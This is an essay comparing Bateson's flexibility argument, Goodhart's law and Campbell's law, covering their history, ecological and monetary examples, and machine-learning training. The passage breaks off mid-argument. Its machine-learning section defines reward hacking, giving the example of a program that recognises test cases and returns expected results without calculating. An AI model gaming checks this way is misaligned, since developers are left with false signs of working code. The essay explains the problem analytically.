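# Bateson's Flexibility Argument, Goodhart's Law and Campbell's Law Compared

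## What the three authors said, and when

Bateson's flexibility argument, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are three claims about what goes wrong when people steer a complex system by a single quantity. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, the economist Charles Goodhart and the social psychologist Donald Campbell put them forward between 1970 and 1976. Bateson was concerned with damage to a system's room for change, Goodhart with damage to a statistical relationship, and Campbell with damage to both a measure and the activity it measures. Later writers have often conflated Goodhart's claim with Campbell's. Researchers in machine learning, who train computer programs to raise a numerical score, now use both names for failures in their own work, but they are less familiar with Bateson's argument.

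A town library can illustrate the basic terms. The council's *goal* is for residents to find books worth their time. Nobody can count that directly, so the council counts loans instead. Loans are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. A proxy is also an *indicator* when somebody collects or publishes it about a social process, as governments do with crime rates and test scores. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the council, and through it the staff, push for more loans. A line in the annual report applies little pressure, while a rule that cuts the budget of any branch whose loans fall applies a lot.

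When the pressure to raise loans is light, the proxy may serve the goal well enough. The branch opens later in the evening, loans rise, and readers are better off. But staff under heavy pressure may fill the shelves with whatever circulates fastest and record every renewal as a new loan. This is usually called *overoptimization*, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe as using a metric so much "that further optimization is ineffective or harmful".

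Goodhart would have looked at the library's old records, in which branches with more loans also had more contented readers. That pattern may not survive the new budget rule. Campbell would have noticed the false count of renewals and the poorer shelves. Bateson would have asked about the staff hours, shelf space and money that the branch once had to spare. If lending now takes up all of them, the branch cannot start a literacy class or cope with a flooded cellar, even if its loan figures are accurate.

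### Three problems and three claims

In October 1970 Bateson chaired a small conference on restructuring the ecology of a great city, funded by the Wenner-Gren Foundation. The plan was to examine ecological theory with planners from the office of John Lindsay, then mayor of New York. Bateson wrote a position paper, which the magazine *Radical Software* published the next year. In it he admitted that he knew little about Manhattan, and he offered the planners a general account of living systems. Its central term was *flexibility*, which he defined as "uncommitted potentiality for change". A system has flexibility as long as its variables can still move within tolerable limits, and *slack* is unused flexibility. Bateson claimed that a civilization which uses up its flexibility for short-term advantage loses the ability to adapt, and that this happens most surely when people choose their actions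 to maximize single variables.

Goodhart worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England, where he became Chief Adviser (McIntyre 2000). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In his later account, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed the rule that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. A *regularity* here is a relationship seen in past data, such as that between the quantity of money and national income.

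Campbell, a specialist in research methods, wanted to know whether social programmes work. According to the National Academy of Sciences' page *Donald T. Campbell*, he believed that experiments could improve public policy. Experiments need measures of success, and Campbell came to distrust those measures once jobs and budgets depended on them. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, stated two "pessimistic laws" in a single sentence. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. *Corruption* here covers damage to both the number and the activity it measures, whether or not anyone is bribed.

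None of the three presented his claim as an established result, although the word "law" makes two of the claims sound like one. Goodhart calls his sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Campbell limited his laws, at least at first, to the American scene and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", although a few pages later he took reports on Soviet factories as a sign that the problem might be universal. Bateson reasoned from a general theory to claims about cities and civilizations, and gave examples such as the deforestation of Europe, but did not test any of the claims.

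### The dates

Each claim exists in more than one version, and the versions differ in ways that matter for deciding who said what first.

| Date | Author | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 1968 | Campbell | Gives an early version of *Reforms as Experiments* as a lecture at Northwestern University |
| April 1969 | Campbell | Publishes *Reforms as Experiments* |
| 26–31 October 1970 | Bateson | Takes his position paper to the conference on cities |
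| 1971 | Bateson | Publishes a first version in *Radical Software* |
| April and September 1971 | Campbell | Speaks to two psychological associations from *Methods for the Experimenting Society* |
| 1972 | Bateson | Reprints the conference essay, edited and enlarged, in a collection |
| 5–10 May 1974 | Campbell | Presents a version of his paper on planned social change at Visegrád, Hungary |
| 1975 | Goodhart | States his law in Sydney |
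| December 1976 | Campbell | Issues the paper that contains the two laws |

The 1971 printing of Bateson's essay already describes courses of action that bring a quick advantage, become routine and later prove disastrous. It does not include the remark that the process is deadlier when people maximize single variables. That remark, the closest Bateson comes to Goodhart and Campbell, is in the 1972 text. The flexibility argument therefore dates from 1970, but its application to single quantities can be securely dated only to 1972.

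According to a note on the first page of his 1976 paper, Campbell presented "a version" of it at Visegrád in May 1974, and he still addresses his listeners in the text. But the reference list includes work dated 1975, so he was still revising after the conference. He may well have read out the two laws there in the words that people now quote, but the printed paper does not prove it.

### Who was first

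Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell deserves priority over Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant grant that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), which cites Rodamar, states more firmly that Campbell and Goodhart noted the problem independently, Campbell first.

Campbell's earlier papers support this order. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Campbell warned that once governments use records publicly as social indicators, politically motivated changes in record keeping will follow. He added that indicators tend to become "the goal of social action" in place of the problems they imperfectly reflect. These warnings match the two halves of his later law fairly closely, and they appeared in print six years before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. In 1971, in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, Campbell stressed that indicators are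 likely to change in validity once decisions depend on them. That paper circulated widely among colleagues but was not printed in its original form until 1991.

The 1969 and 1971 papers lack the graded claim that more use brings more corruption. If priority goes to the person who first stated a general law, the answer is less clear, since Goodhart produced his sentence in 1975 and Campbell's reached print at the end of 1976. Citation habits add to the confusion. Manheim, for example, dates Campbell's paper by a 1979 printing, which makes it seem to come four years after Goodhart's, although a version of it came a year before. Still, Rodamar's case seems sound on substance.

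Who came first matters less than it may appear, because Campbell and Goodhart did not find the same thing. A false crime figure is a different event from a broken relationship between money and income, so each man may well have been the first to state his own law.

Others had noticed before Campbell and Goodhart that people bend their work toward whatever their superiors count. In 1956, V. F. Ridgway published an essay on the harmful effects of performance measures. Campbell cites it and notes Ridgway's doubt that using several indicators together would help, though Campbell himself favoured that remedy. He also cites books from 1954 and 1957 that describe how Soviet factories distorted production to meet numerical goals. In 1971, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz described how people skilled at a subtle task can satisfy a crude measure of it while neglecting the task. The American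 economist Robert Lucas published a critique in 1976 that has much in common with Goodhart's law. He argued that people change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so estimates made under the old policy mislead. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's point, but not the theory behind it.

### A shared source?

The authors' own papers give little support for a common origin, although the three warnings appeared within six years. Goodhart's account of how his law spread mentions Lucas and several later scholars, but not Campbell or Bateson. Campbell's 1976 paper does not cite Bateson.

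Bateson twice says that he is following Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. The introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* describes his homeostat, a model of how a living thing learns and adapts, which had a small number of "essential variables". The flexibility argument depends on a picture Bateson took from Ashby, in which a system is a set of interlinked variables, each with an upper and a lower threshold beyond which lie discomfort, illness and finally death.

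Campbell is the more interesting candidate for a link, because he and Ashby shared a subject. Ashby wrote about adaptation by trial and error as early as 1945. Campbell's best-known theoretical idea, from 1960, is "blind variation and selective retention": creatures and thinkers produce trials without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. The two ideas are clearly similar, but Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, reports that Campbell's 1960 paper gave considerable attention to the philosophical writings of Alexander Bain, Paul Souriau, Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, which Mark Bickhard finished after Campbell's death, trace the idea's application to creative thought through Bain, Jevons, James, Mach and Poincaré. Heylighen (1997), who wrote with Campbell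 in the 1990s, saw almost no disagreement between his philosophy and Campbell's, but he called his own approach "evolutionary-cybernetic" to distinguish it from Campbell's, and he cited Ashby for the cybernetic part.

Campbell knew the vocabulary of cybernetics. In 1969 he compared public alarm over traffic deaths to a negative feedback system, and in 1971 he described idealized markets as "self-regulatory cybernetic feedback systems". Such language was common among social scientists by then. He may well have read Ashby too, but that alone would not make Ashby the origin of his law. The 1976 paper does not list Ashby among its references, and its argument about indicators depends on administrators, teachers and officials who have something to gain from a number, not on Ashby's thresholds. The evidence supports Ashby's influence on Bateson only.

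### How one sentence came to stand for two laws

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes not from Goodhart but from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. She was building on Keith Hoskin, who had discussed the law the year before in an essay on accountability. McIntyre, a Cambridge scientist who kept a web page on the law's history, described Strathern's version as more succinct and more general than the original. It is both, but its generality has a drawback.

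Goodhart's sentence describes a relationship between two quantities, one that the authorities can influence and one that they care about. Strathern mentions only the measure. She says that it goes bad but not how, so her version covers both a measure that stops predicting something else, as in Goodhart, and one that people start to falsify, as in Campbell. It leaves out the second of Campbell's laws, that the schools, police forces and offices behind the indicator deteriorate along with it. It also doesn't cover Bateson's argument, since a system can exhaust its flexibility while every measure of it stays accurate.

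Later definitions moved further from Goodhart's. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes Strathern and explains the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. McIntyre likewise compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it. But Goodhart's sentence is about pressure applied for control, and a central bank that only records the money stock applies none. Even attempts to distinguish the laws tend to start from Strathern's wording. In *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, the programmer alexwlchan gives her sentence as Goodhart's law. He usefully distinguishes the value of a measure from the social pressure it creates, and quotes a colleague's view that people in the technology industry mostly mean Campbell's law when they cite Goodhart's. Manheim and Garrabrant suggest that wider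 interpretation has left the term's meaning unclear.

### How a model learns from a score

The same confusion about the laws also occurs in machine learning. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given an input *x*, such as a question, it produces an output *y*, such as an answer. The rule by which it chooses outputs is its *policy*. In the relevant kind of training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each output receives a score *R(x, y)*, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. This procedure raises the average of *R*. The developers' goal, such as helpful and truthful answers, affects the result only so far as *R* reflects it, so *R* is a proxy for that goal.

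People can score the outputs themselves, but this is slow and expensive. For tasks with checkable results, an automatic test can produce the score, for example by running a program's tests or checking a sum. Developers can also train a *reward model*. They show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model to predict those choices. The reward model can then score far more answers than any staff could read. This score can differ from the goal in two ways, since the raters may prefer a worse answer and the reward model may mispredict the raters.

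Optimization pressure also has a fairly definite meaning in this setting. It grows with the number of training rounds or, in a simpler method that does not change the parameters, with the number of candidate answers from which a developer picks the highest-scoring one. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. For example, a program might recognize the test cases and return the expected results without doing the calculation.

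Ashton, in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, extends the old names to reinforcement learning, using "Campbell-Goodhart's law" to mean the mistake of trying to influence a variable that is correlated with the goal but does not reliably cause it. In a simple example, a standard "off-policy" algorithm, which learns from behaviour other than that of its current policy, made this mistake, while an "on-policy" one, which learns from the results of its current behaviour, did not. The definition covers part of what troubled Goodhart but leaves out the corruption Campbell described, in which people alter the record or the work because something they care about depends on the number.

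## Bateson: maximizing one variable uses up the capacity to change

Bateson wanted to give the New York planners a way to judge a city's health without first deciding what the city should be like. He advised them to pay less attention to the level of any variable, such as population or traffic, and more to how much it could still change. He defined a healthy civilization as one whose flexibility matches that of its environment, with even the most basic features of the whole system open to slow change.

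### How one tight variable stiffens the others

Bateson's argument begins with an idea he took from Ashby, that each variable in a system has limits of tolerance. The system adapts by moving its variables within these limits. A runner's heart speeds up, for example, to keep her muscles supplied with oxygen. Under stress, a variable may have to stay close to one of its limits. Bateson called such a system "up tight" in respect to that variable, borrowing a phrase from the youth culture of the day.

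The variables are linked, so a change in one usually moves others. If one variable is already at its limit, any change that would push it further becomes dangerous, so even variables far from their own limits lose their freedom to change. In extreme cases, the only changes still possible are those that shift the limit of the tight variable. Bateson's example is an overpopulated society, which looks for more food, new roads and more houses. These make crowding more comfortable, so the crowding can continue. Bateson thought that such ad hoc relief leads to deeper ecological damage in the long run. When a later shock comes, no variable can move far enough to absorb it.

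It also matters which variables are free. An acrobat stays on a high wire by continually moving his arms, and if somebody ties them, he falls. Bateson thought that modern societies, and the United States in particular, had fixed the variables that should move and freed the ones that should stay constant. Legislators find it easy to fix the superficial details of behaviour and hard to fix the principles on which a society rests, so as laws multiply, the details become rigid while the principles drift. Bateson allowed an exception for a society that is working out a new way of life. It may need freedom in its most basic variables, just as an acrobat who is still learning needs a net so that he is free to fall.

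### A model with three variables

The town library can serve as a small model. Suppose that a branch has 12 staff hours a day and divides them, in whole hours, among lending (*L*), classes (*C*) and upkeep of the building (*U*). Each activity breaks down with fewer than 2 hours and cannot use more than 8. Every hour of lending produces 20 loans. So

*L* + *C* + *U* = 12, with each of the three between 2 and 8.

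A branch that spends 4 hours on each activity makes 80 loans a day and can divide the 8 hours not spent on lending in five ways. When the council orders it to maximize loans, lending rises to its limit of 8 hours and loans rise to 160. That leaves 4 hours, and classes and upkeep must have 2 each. The staff cannot give either of them another hour without taking it from lending, which would violate the order, or from the other, which would then break down.

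Suppose next that the cellar floods and upkeep needs at least 4 hours a day for some weeks.

| Hours of lending | Loans a day | Ways to divide the other hours | Ways that cope with the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 120 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 140 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 160 | 1 | 0 |

The branch loses its ability to cope between 6 and 7 hours of lending. Loans keep rising steadily through that point, so the council sees only improvement.

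The council might respond by paying for a thirteenth hour and a desk large enough for 9 hours of lending. If the order stands, the new hour goes to lending, loans reach 180, and classes and upkeep still have 2 hours each. The same thing happens in Bateson's overpopulated society, where new roads and houses raise the limit and the population grows to fill them.

The council's mistake in this example is to maximize loans in a system that also needs other things. Loans may well be worth having, and the count of them is already perfect, so better measurement would not help. Every loan is to a real reader, an hour of lending still yields 20 loans, and no member of staff has cheated.

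The result depends on the variables sharing a fixed total of hours. If loans could rise only when classes brought in borrowers, an order to maximize loans would protect the classes. Bateson's argument applies only when the maximized variable competes with the others for a limited resource.

### Why the budget is "fractionating"

Bateson wrote that a budget of flexibility is "fractionating", whereas a budget of money or energy is subtractive. The 1971 printing in *Radical Software* has "multiplicative or fractionating". Neither version explains the term, but Bateson had worked out the idea in 1963 while writing about evolution.

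An organism can live in a certain set of states. One mutation restricts it to a subset, *s*₁, and another mutation to a subset, *s*₂. An organism with both mutations has to live in the overlap, *s*₁ ∩ *s*₂, which is usually smaller than either. If the mutations require opposite adjustments from the body, the overlap is empty, and two changes that the organism could survive separately will kill it together. Even improvements restrict the states available to the organism. Bateson noted that a better diet rules out the stunted growth that the organism might need in some other emergency.

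The library can arrange its hours in 28 ways. Requiring at least 6 hours of upkeep leaves 6 of them, as does requiring at least 6 hours of classes, but requiring both leaves none. Requiring at least 6 hours of upkeep and no more than 3 hours of lending leaves 5. Hours can be added and subtracted like money, but arrangements cannot, because the number a commitment rules out depends on the commitments the system has already made.

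An organism can slowly regain flexibility. A man who goes from sea level to 10,000 feet pants, and his heart races. He survives, but he has used up responses he might need in another emergency. If he stays, slower changes in his body replace these responses, making them available again. The slower changes are harder to reverse than panting, so he has regained his quick responses by becoming more committed to living at that height.

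### Why spare room does not stay spare

Bateson thought that slack in a system seldom lasts, because many parts of a society are "regenerative", meaning that their growth feeds further growth, and they expand into any available room. If a variable stays near the middle of its range for too long, other variables encroach on the unused parts of that range until it cannot move without disturbing them. He regarded this as another description of habit formation. People stop examining an idea that has worked many times and build other ideas on it, which makes the old idea hard to change.

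The newsletter essay *Encroaching flexibility* gives the everyday example of organisations whose staff are too busy with routine demands to deal with a pressing need. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes the same tendency on a larger scale. Competition pushes operators to cut spare minutes from train timetables and airline schedules, and banks to reduce their capital buffers, until a major breakdown occurs. Regulators then step in, and the cycle starts again. In the paper's account of supply chains, firms are most tempted to cut their stocks when those stocks are only just sufficient, because crises are still extremely rare at that point and the cuts seem harmless.

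Bateson saw two ways to keep a variable flexible. People can exercise it, as athletes push their heart and lungs to extremes to preserve their range, or they can directly restrain whatever encroaches on it. He thought his contemporaries relied too much on restraint. For example, they passed laws to defend civil liberties when it might have been more effective to encourage people to use those liberties more often. Yet he told city planners to create flexibility for the city and then prevent the city from expanding into it, and he said their recommendations on that point must be "tyrannical".

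### Why single variables make it worse

In 1972, Bateson remarked in a parenthesis that maximizing single variables makes the loss of flexibility "more surely lethal", but he did not derive this claim. One reason, which follows from his account of limits, is that maximizing a variable takes it to its limit even without outside stress. A librarian who wants enough loans can stop at 80 a day, whereas one who wants as many as possible stops only when something prevents any more.

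The same essay suggests another reason when it discusses how organisms meet their needs. Appetite, habit and social convention govern eating, and hunger plays a smaller part than one might expect. Because eating has several causes, people keep eating when one fails. If low blood sugar alone controlled eating, any disturbance of that pathway would be fatal. Bateson observed that planners and engineers tend to build things that meet a specified need directly, and he thought this made their products less viable.

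### DDT

In March 1970, seven months before the conference, Bateson testified to a committee of the Hawaii State Senate on behalf of a University of Hawaii committee on ecology. He supported a bill, which later passed, to set up a state Office of Environmental Quality Control. He mainly warned that ad hoc measures leave the deeper causes of a problem in place and usually allow them to grow, and he gave the history of the insecticide DDT as an example.

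As Bateson told it, the 1939 discovery that DDT killed insects won a Nobel Prize. Farmers wanted DDT to raise production, and armies wanted it to protect troops overseas from malaria. Bateson saw it as treating the symptoms of an underlying problem, population growth. By 1950 scientists knew that DDT was seriously toxic to many other animals. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made the danger widely known in 1962.

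By then industry had committed itself heavily to making DDT, the target insects were becoming immune, the animals that ate those insects were dying out, and DDT had allowed the world's population to increase. Bateson said that the world had become "addicted" to a measure that began as a stopgap. Governments began to prohibit or control DDT only in 1970. He did not think anyone could be sure that humans would survive the DDT already in circulation, which would remain for twenty years even if all use stopped at once.

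Researchers had found significant amounts of DDT in Antarctic penguins, and Bateson concluded from this that it was "reasonably certain" that all fish-eating birds were doomed, along with the carnivorous land birds and the birds that had once eaten insect pests. He thought that carnivorous fish would probably soon contain too much DDT for people to eat and might die out. Earthworms might vanish from sprayed areas, with unknown effects on forests. Scientists believed that the plankton of the high seas was still unaffected.

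The testimony does not use the word "flexibility", but the 1971 printing of the conference essay refers readers to a statement on the problems facing the Hawaii office for its discussion of ad hoc measures. Three of the four developments fit the argument closely because each made it harder to stop using the insecticide. With fewer natural predators, farmers had lost another means of controlling pests. Manufacturers had capital tied up in one product, and a larger population needed the harvests it protected. This happened even though the insecticide did kill insects and nobody had to falsify a yield. Other parts fit less well. The poisoning of birds was a side effect that would have been just as harmful in a society with plenty of room to change. People were also not strictly maximizing one variable, since they wanted both food and protection from disease.

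### Evidence from managed ecosystems

Ecologists have since studied something close to Bateson's claim, mostly without referring to him. In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (1996), Holling and Meffe used "pathology" to mean the loss of resilience that follows when managers reduce the natural variation in a system. They argued that after early success, an agency drops research and monitoring to concentrate on controlling the system more efficiently, while society invests in the controlled resource, comes to depend on it and demands more control. They proposed a "Golden Rule" that management should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

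*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, a companion chapter by Holling (1996), has the clearest cases. On the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds once grazed in intense bursts with long pauses. Some grasses grow fast but suffer in drought, while others have deep roots and survive it. The bursts of grazing held back the fast growers, which allowed both kinds to persist. Ranchers replaced the bursts with moderate, steady grazing by cattle. The land became more productive, but the drought-resistant grasses declined. Eventually, a drought that the old mixture would have survived could turn the grassland into shrub.

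The spruce budworm case comes closer to Bateson's account of encroachment. From the 1950s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against this insect, which strips conifers of their needles. Fewer trees died, and the pulp industry built more mills to use the wood. Moderate infestation persisted across ever larger and more uniform areas of forest, so if spraying had failed, the damage would have been worse than in any earlier outbreak. In the late 1970s, an inventory in New Brunswick showed that there would not be enough timber for the existing mills. The outcome was less bleak than Bateson would have predicted, because a new law changed how forests were licensed, and local firms and officials adapted. Holling, who had first described this pathology in the early 1970s, wrote that by the 1980s he had begun to see it as a phase that a crisis could end.

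Holling also looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which flourish even though they keep their temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal point. He compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive, which was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, whose temperature varies most, 30 for cold-blooded animals in water and 20 for warm-blooded ones. He concluded that regulation reduces resilience in the part it regulates. Three broad groups of animals are weak evidence for such a general rule, since they differ in much besides temperature control. His explanation of why birds and mammals still do well is more helpful. Five overlapping mechanisms, from sweating to heat production, control their temperature. Like the acrobat, they hold one variable constant by letting others change. Their steady temperature lets them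 be active in many more places.

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, examined the same question using mathematical models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland. In each model, they compared ordinary management with management that smooths out fluctuations over a few years. Each system has a threshold beyond which it shifts to a different state. The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter it each year. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water, and above 1.84 grams the lake turns murky and full of algae.

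In the lake model, a sewage plant operator adjusts the discharge to cancel out recent shocks. Water quality then varies less over periods shorter than about six years but more over longer ones, and the lake leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load. In the fishery model, smoothing the catch makes the stock collapse at a lower harvest rate. In the rangeland model, grass declines gently as ranchers add cattle under ordinary management. When managers clear woody plants to steady the supply of grass, the grass collapses to nothing at a lower number of cattle.

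The explanation lies in the timing of the fluctuations. In a linear system, where responses are proportional to causes, control of this kind cannot remove variance but only move it between fast and slow fluctuations. If *V*(*f*) is the variance at frequency *f*, then

∫ log *V*(*f*) d*f* = constant.

Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. A slow swing is more dangerous than a fast one of the same size, because it keeps the system near the threshold for longer. The three models are nonlinear, so the formula does not strictly apply to them, but they behaved similarly. Carpenter and colleagues add that managers who suppress variation also lose information, because growing fluctuations are a warning that a threshold is near.

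These results support Bateson's conclusion better than his mechanism. The simulated managers were steadying a variable, whereas Bateson's planners maximize one, and the damage came from slow swings, not from a tight variable preventing connected variables from changing. The authors also say they studied only a limited family of models.

Wildfire provides a later test of Bateson's argument. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only how people fought them. When firefighters tried to put out every fire, they stopped the mild ones, but the extreme ones escaped. On average, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than twice as large as with no suppression. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared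 with 4%. As the simulated climate dried, the burned area doubled every 14 years, compared with every 39.

Most of this is a selection effect, which appears immediately and requires no loss of flexibility. Bateson's argument applies better to what Kreider and colleagues call the suppression paradox, in which each fire that people put out leaves fuel for a worse one. The kind of control also matters. In their simulations, a policy that fought intense fires harder than mild ones reduced the high-severity share by about 17% compared with no suppression. Heavy suppression still lowered the total burned area in the same simulations. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89% in a model of a Mediterranean landscape.

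### Objections

Bateson called flexibility a resource as precious as oil or titanium and told planners to budget it, but he gave no unit for measuring it. This gap is serious because an observer can say after any collapse that flexibility had run out, and nobody can show otherwise without an earlier measurement. Cox (2016) similarly complains in *The Pathology of Command and Control* that the main proponents of the ecologists' theory stated it only in ordinary language, so researchers cannot be sure they are testing the same thing.

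Flexibility can be measured in particular cases. Holling defines resilience as the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes, and Carpenter's group could find the phosphorus load at which the model lake changed state. Both quantities could be estimated in advance. But degrees of body temperature and grams of phosphorus have no common scale, and the number of arrangements in the library example would change if the staff divided their time into half hours. Bateson's flexibility budget is therefore usable for a single system with known limits, but much less so for a civilization.

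Cox also records a counter-argument: because variables are linked, attention to one may protect the others. Conservation under the US Endangered Species Act often concentrates on one indicator species, in the hope that whatever keeps it alive will preserve the rest of its habitat. Biologists still debate whether this works. Cox also points out that any form of government needs some control and simplification, but this doesn't settle how much.

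Slack also costs money. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models firms that depend on one another for goods they cannot replace. Low stocks save on storage but expose the whole economy to cascading shortages. For shocks of a given size, a large economy will almost surely collapse eventually if stocks are below a minimum level. Firms could use this minimum to judge how much slack is enough for shocks of that size, but they cannot know how large the next shock will be. *Resilience* (2026), a review, accepts such trade-offs and concludes that resilient systems cannot maximize any single feature, whether stability or performance.

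In the 1971 printing, Bateson wrote that flexibility is "not an absolute value" and that its purpose is to keep certain other conditions stable. The conditions he chose were the processes by which a culture passes itself on through the family, the school and the church, and he wanted the rest of society to stay flexible so that these could remain stable. That choice is political and cannot be derived from the theory of limits and links.

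The failed forecasts are harder to excuse. Bateson declared all fish-eating birds doomed, but ospreys and pelicans survive more than fifty years later. Restrictions on DDT surely helped, but they do not fully excuse the forecast, because he based it on the DDT that had already spread as far as Antarctica. By 1971 he had added a note that fish would probably become poisonous from mercury instead. The error does not refute the mechanism, but it shows that he misjudged how close these species were to their limits, and a planner who wants to use his argument has to make the same judgment.

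His remarks on famine and epidemics are troubling for another reason. Bateson listed a refusal to bear with these "age-old correctives" for excess population among the causes of modern pathologies, and in a talk to therapists he complained of a "fantastic compulsion to save individual lives". By speaking of a "refusal", he treats the prevention of famine as part of the problem, so the first remark is hard to read as only a description of how populations once stayed within limits. The flexibility argument does not depend on this view, since a lower birth rate would relieve the same pressure. In Hawaii, Bateson asked only for a balance between births and deaths, and said he had no solution to offer.

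## Goodhart: a statistical relationship breaks when it is used for control

Bateson's argument can hold even when people measure the right thing accurately. Goodhart's law concerns what they can infer from a measurement once they begin to act on it. Goodhart (2006) still wrote, three decades after the Sydney conference, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had helped to estimate the relationship between money and national income, and he was on the staff of the Bank of England when that relationship broke down.

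### The relationship before 1971

A central bank cannot set national income, but it can change interest rates, which affect how much money people hold. If people hold money in a predictable proportion to their incomes, the bank can use the quantity of money as a proxy for spending and try to keep that quantity growing at a suitable rate.

The bank first has to decide what to count as money, because some deposits are easier to spend than others. *Does the money supply really matter* describes the two measures the Bank of England published. Narrow money, or M1, consisted of the public's notes and coin and the private sector's sterling current accounts. Broad money, or M3, also included deposit accounts, foreign currency accounts and public sector deposits.

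Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money* (1970), estimated how much money people in Britain wanted to hold. They used quarterly data from 1955 to 1969, or from 1963 in the case of M3. Their basic equation was

*D* = *k* + *a*·*y* − *c*·*r*,

where *D* is the money people want to hold, *y* is income, *r* is the interest rate on other assets and *k* is a constant, with money and income in logarithms. People take time to adjust, so the model assumed that they close a fixed share of the distance to *D* each quarter. On average they seemed to close about two fifths of it within a year. A rise of one tenth in short-term interest rates, say from 5% to 5.5%, went with an eventual fall of about 10% in M1 but only 2% in M3.

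The equations fitted past data closely. Income, a short-term interest rate and the previous quarter's money accounted for 99.5% of the variation in M3. But money and income had both been rising for years, and two rising series usually seem to fit. When Goodhart and Crockett looked at changes from quarter to quarter, their equations accounted for at most 22% of the variation. They thought the demand for money was probably too unpredictable to guide short-term policy.

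They also had a reason to doubt that the relationship would survive a change of policy. The authorities were trying to keep interest rates steady. When incomes rose, people needed more money and sold government bonds to get it. The Bank bought some of the bonds to stop interest rates from rising, and so put more money into circulation. Money and income would therefore rise together even if money had no effect on income. Goodhart and Crockett compared this with visits to travel agents, which come before trips abroad but do not cause them.

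The pattern in the data thus depended partly on the Bank's own habits. Goodhart and Crockett warned that if the authorities changed the rules, "the old-established regularities might cease to apply". This is a cautious form of Goodhart's law, five years before Sydney and fourteen months after Campbell's first printed warning. It also has more reasoning behind it than Goodhart's later description of the law as a throwaway line suggests.

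### The reform of 1971

For about six years, the British authorities had set ceilings on bank lending. The large high-street banks, called the clearing banks, also had a cartel that fixed their interest rates. They paid 2 percentage points less than Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official rate, on deposit accounts and tied their lending rates to it. In May 1971 the Bank published a plan to end both the ceilings and the cartel, and the new system was running by September.

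The authorities now meant to influence lending mainly through interest rates. They required every bank to hold certain liquid assets worth 12.5% of its relevant liabilities. They could also call for Special Deposits, which required the other banks to place a percentage of their funds with the Bank and left them with less to lend.

In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) recalls that in February 1971, before the reform, he expected a very large jump in lending to individuals. He also expected people to move large and uncertain sums into or out of the deposits counted in M3, for reasons that had little to do with the wider economy. He therefore recommended that the Bank concentrate on M1. He also wanted it to consider keeping the power to cap the interest rates banks offered depositors, in case competition became disorderly.

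The paper the Bank sent to the Treasury toned down the first recommendation and left out the second. It relied on the old data instead. Goodhart and Crockett had found that ceilings on lending had no significant effect on M3, so the Bank reasoned that lifting them should have none either. The old data came entirely from years when the cartel was in force, and Goodhart comments that the Bank's conclusion might have been true if the cartel had survived.

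### Borrowing in order to deposit

Most British companies had money on deposit and an unused overdraft, a right to borrow from a bank up to an agreed limit. A company with a bill for £1 million could pay it from either. The choice depended on the gap between the interest rates on loans and deposits. With a gap of 5 percentage points, borrowing the money and keeping the deposit would cost £50,000 a year. With a gap of half a point it would cost £5,000, and the company might well prefer to keep its deposit in reserve. The supplier receives £1 million either way, but if the company borrows, bank lending and M3 are £1 million higher.

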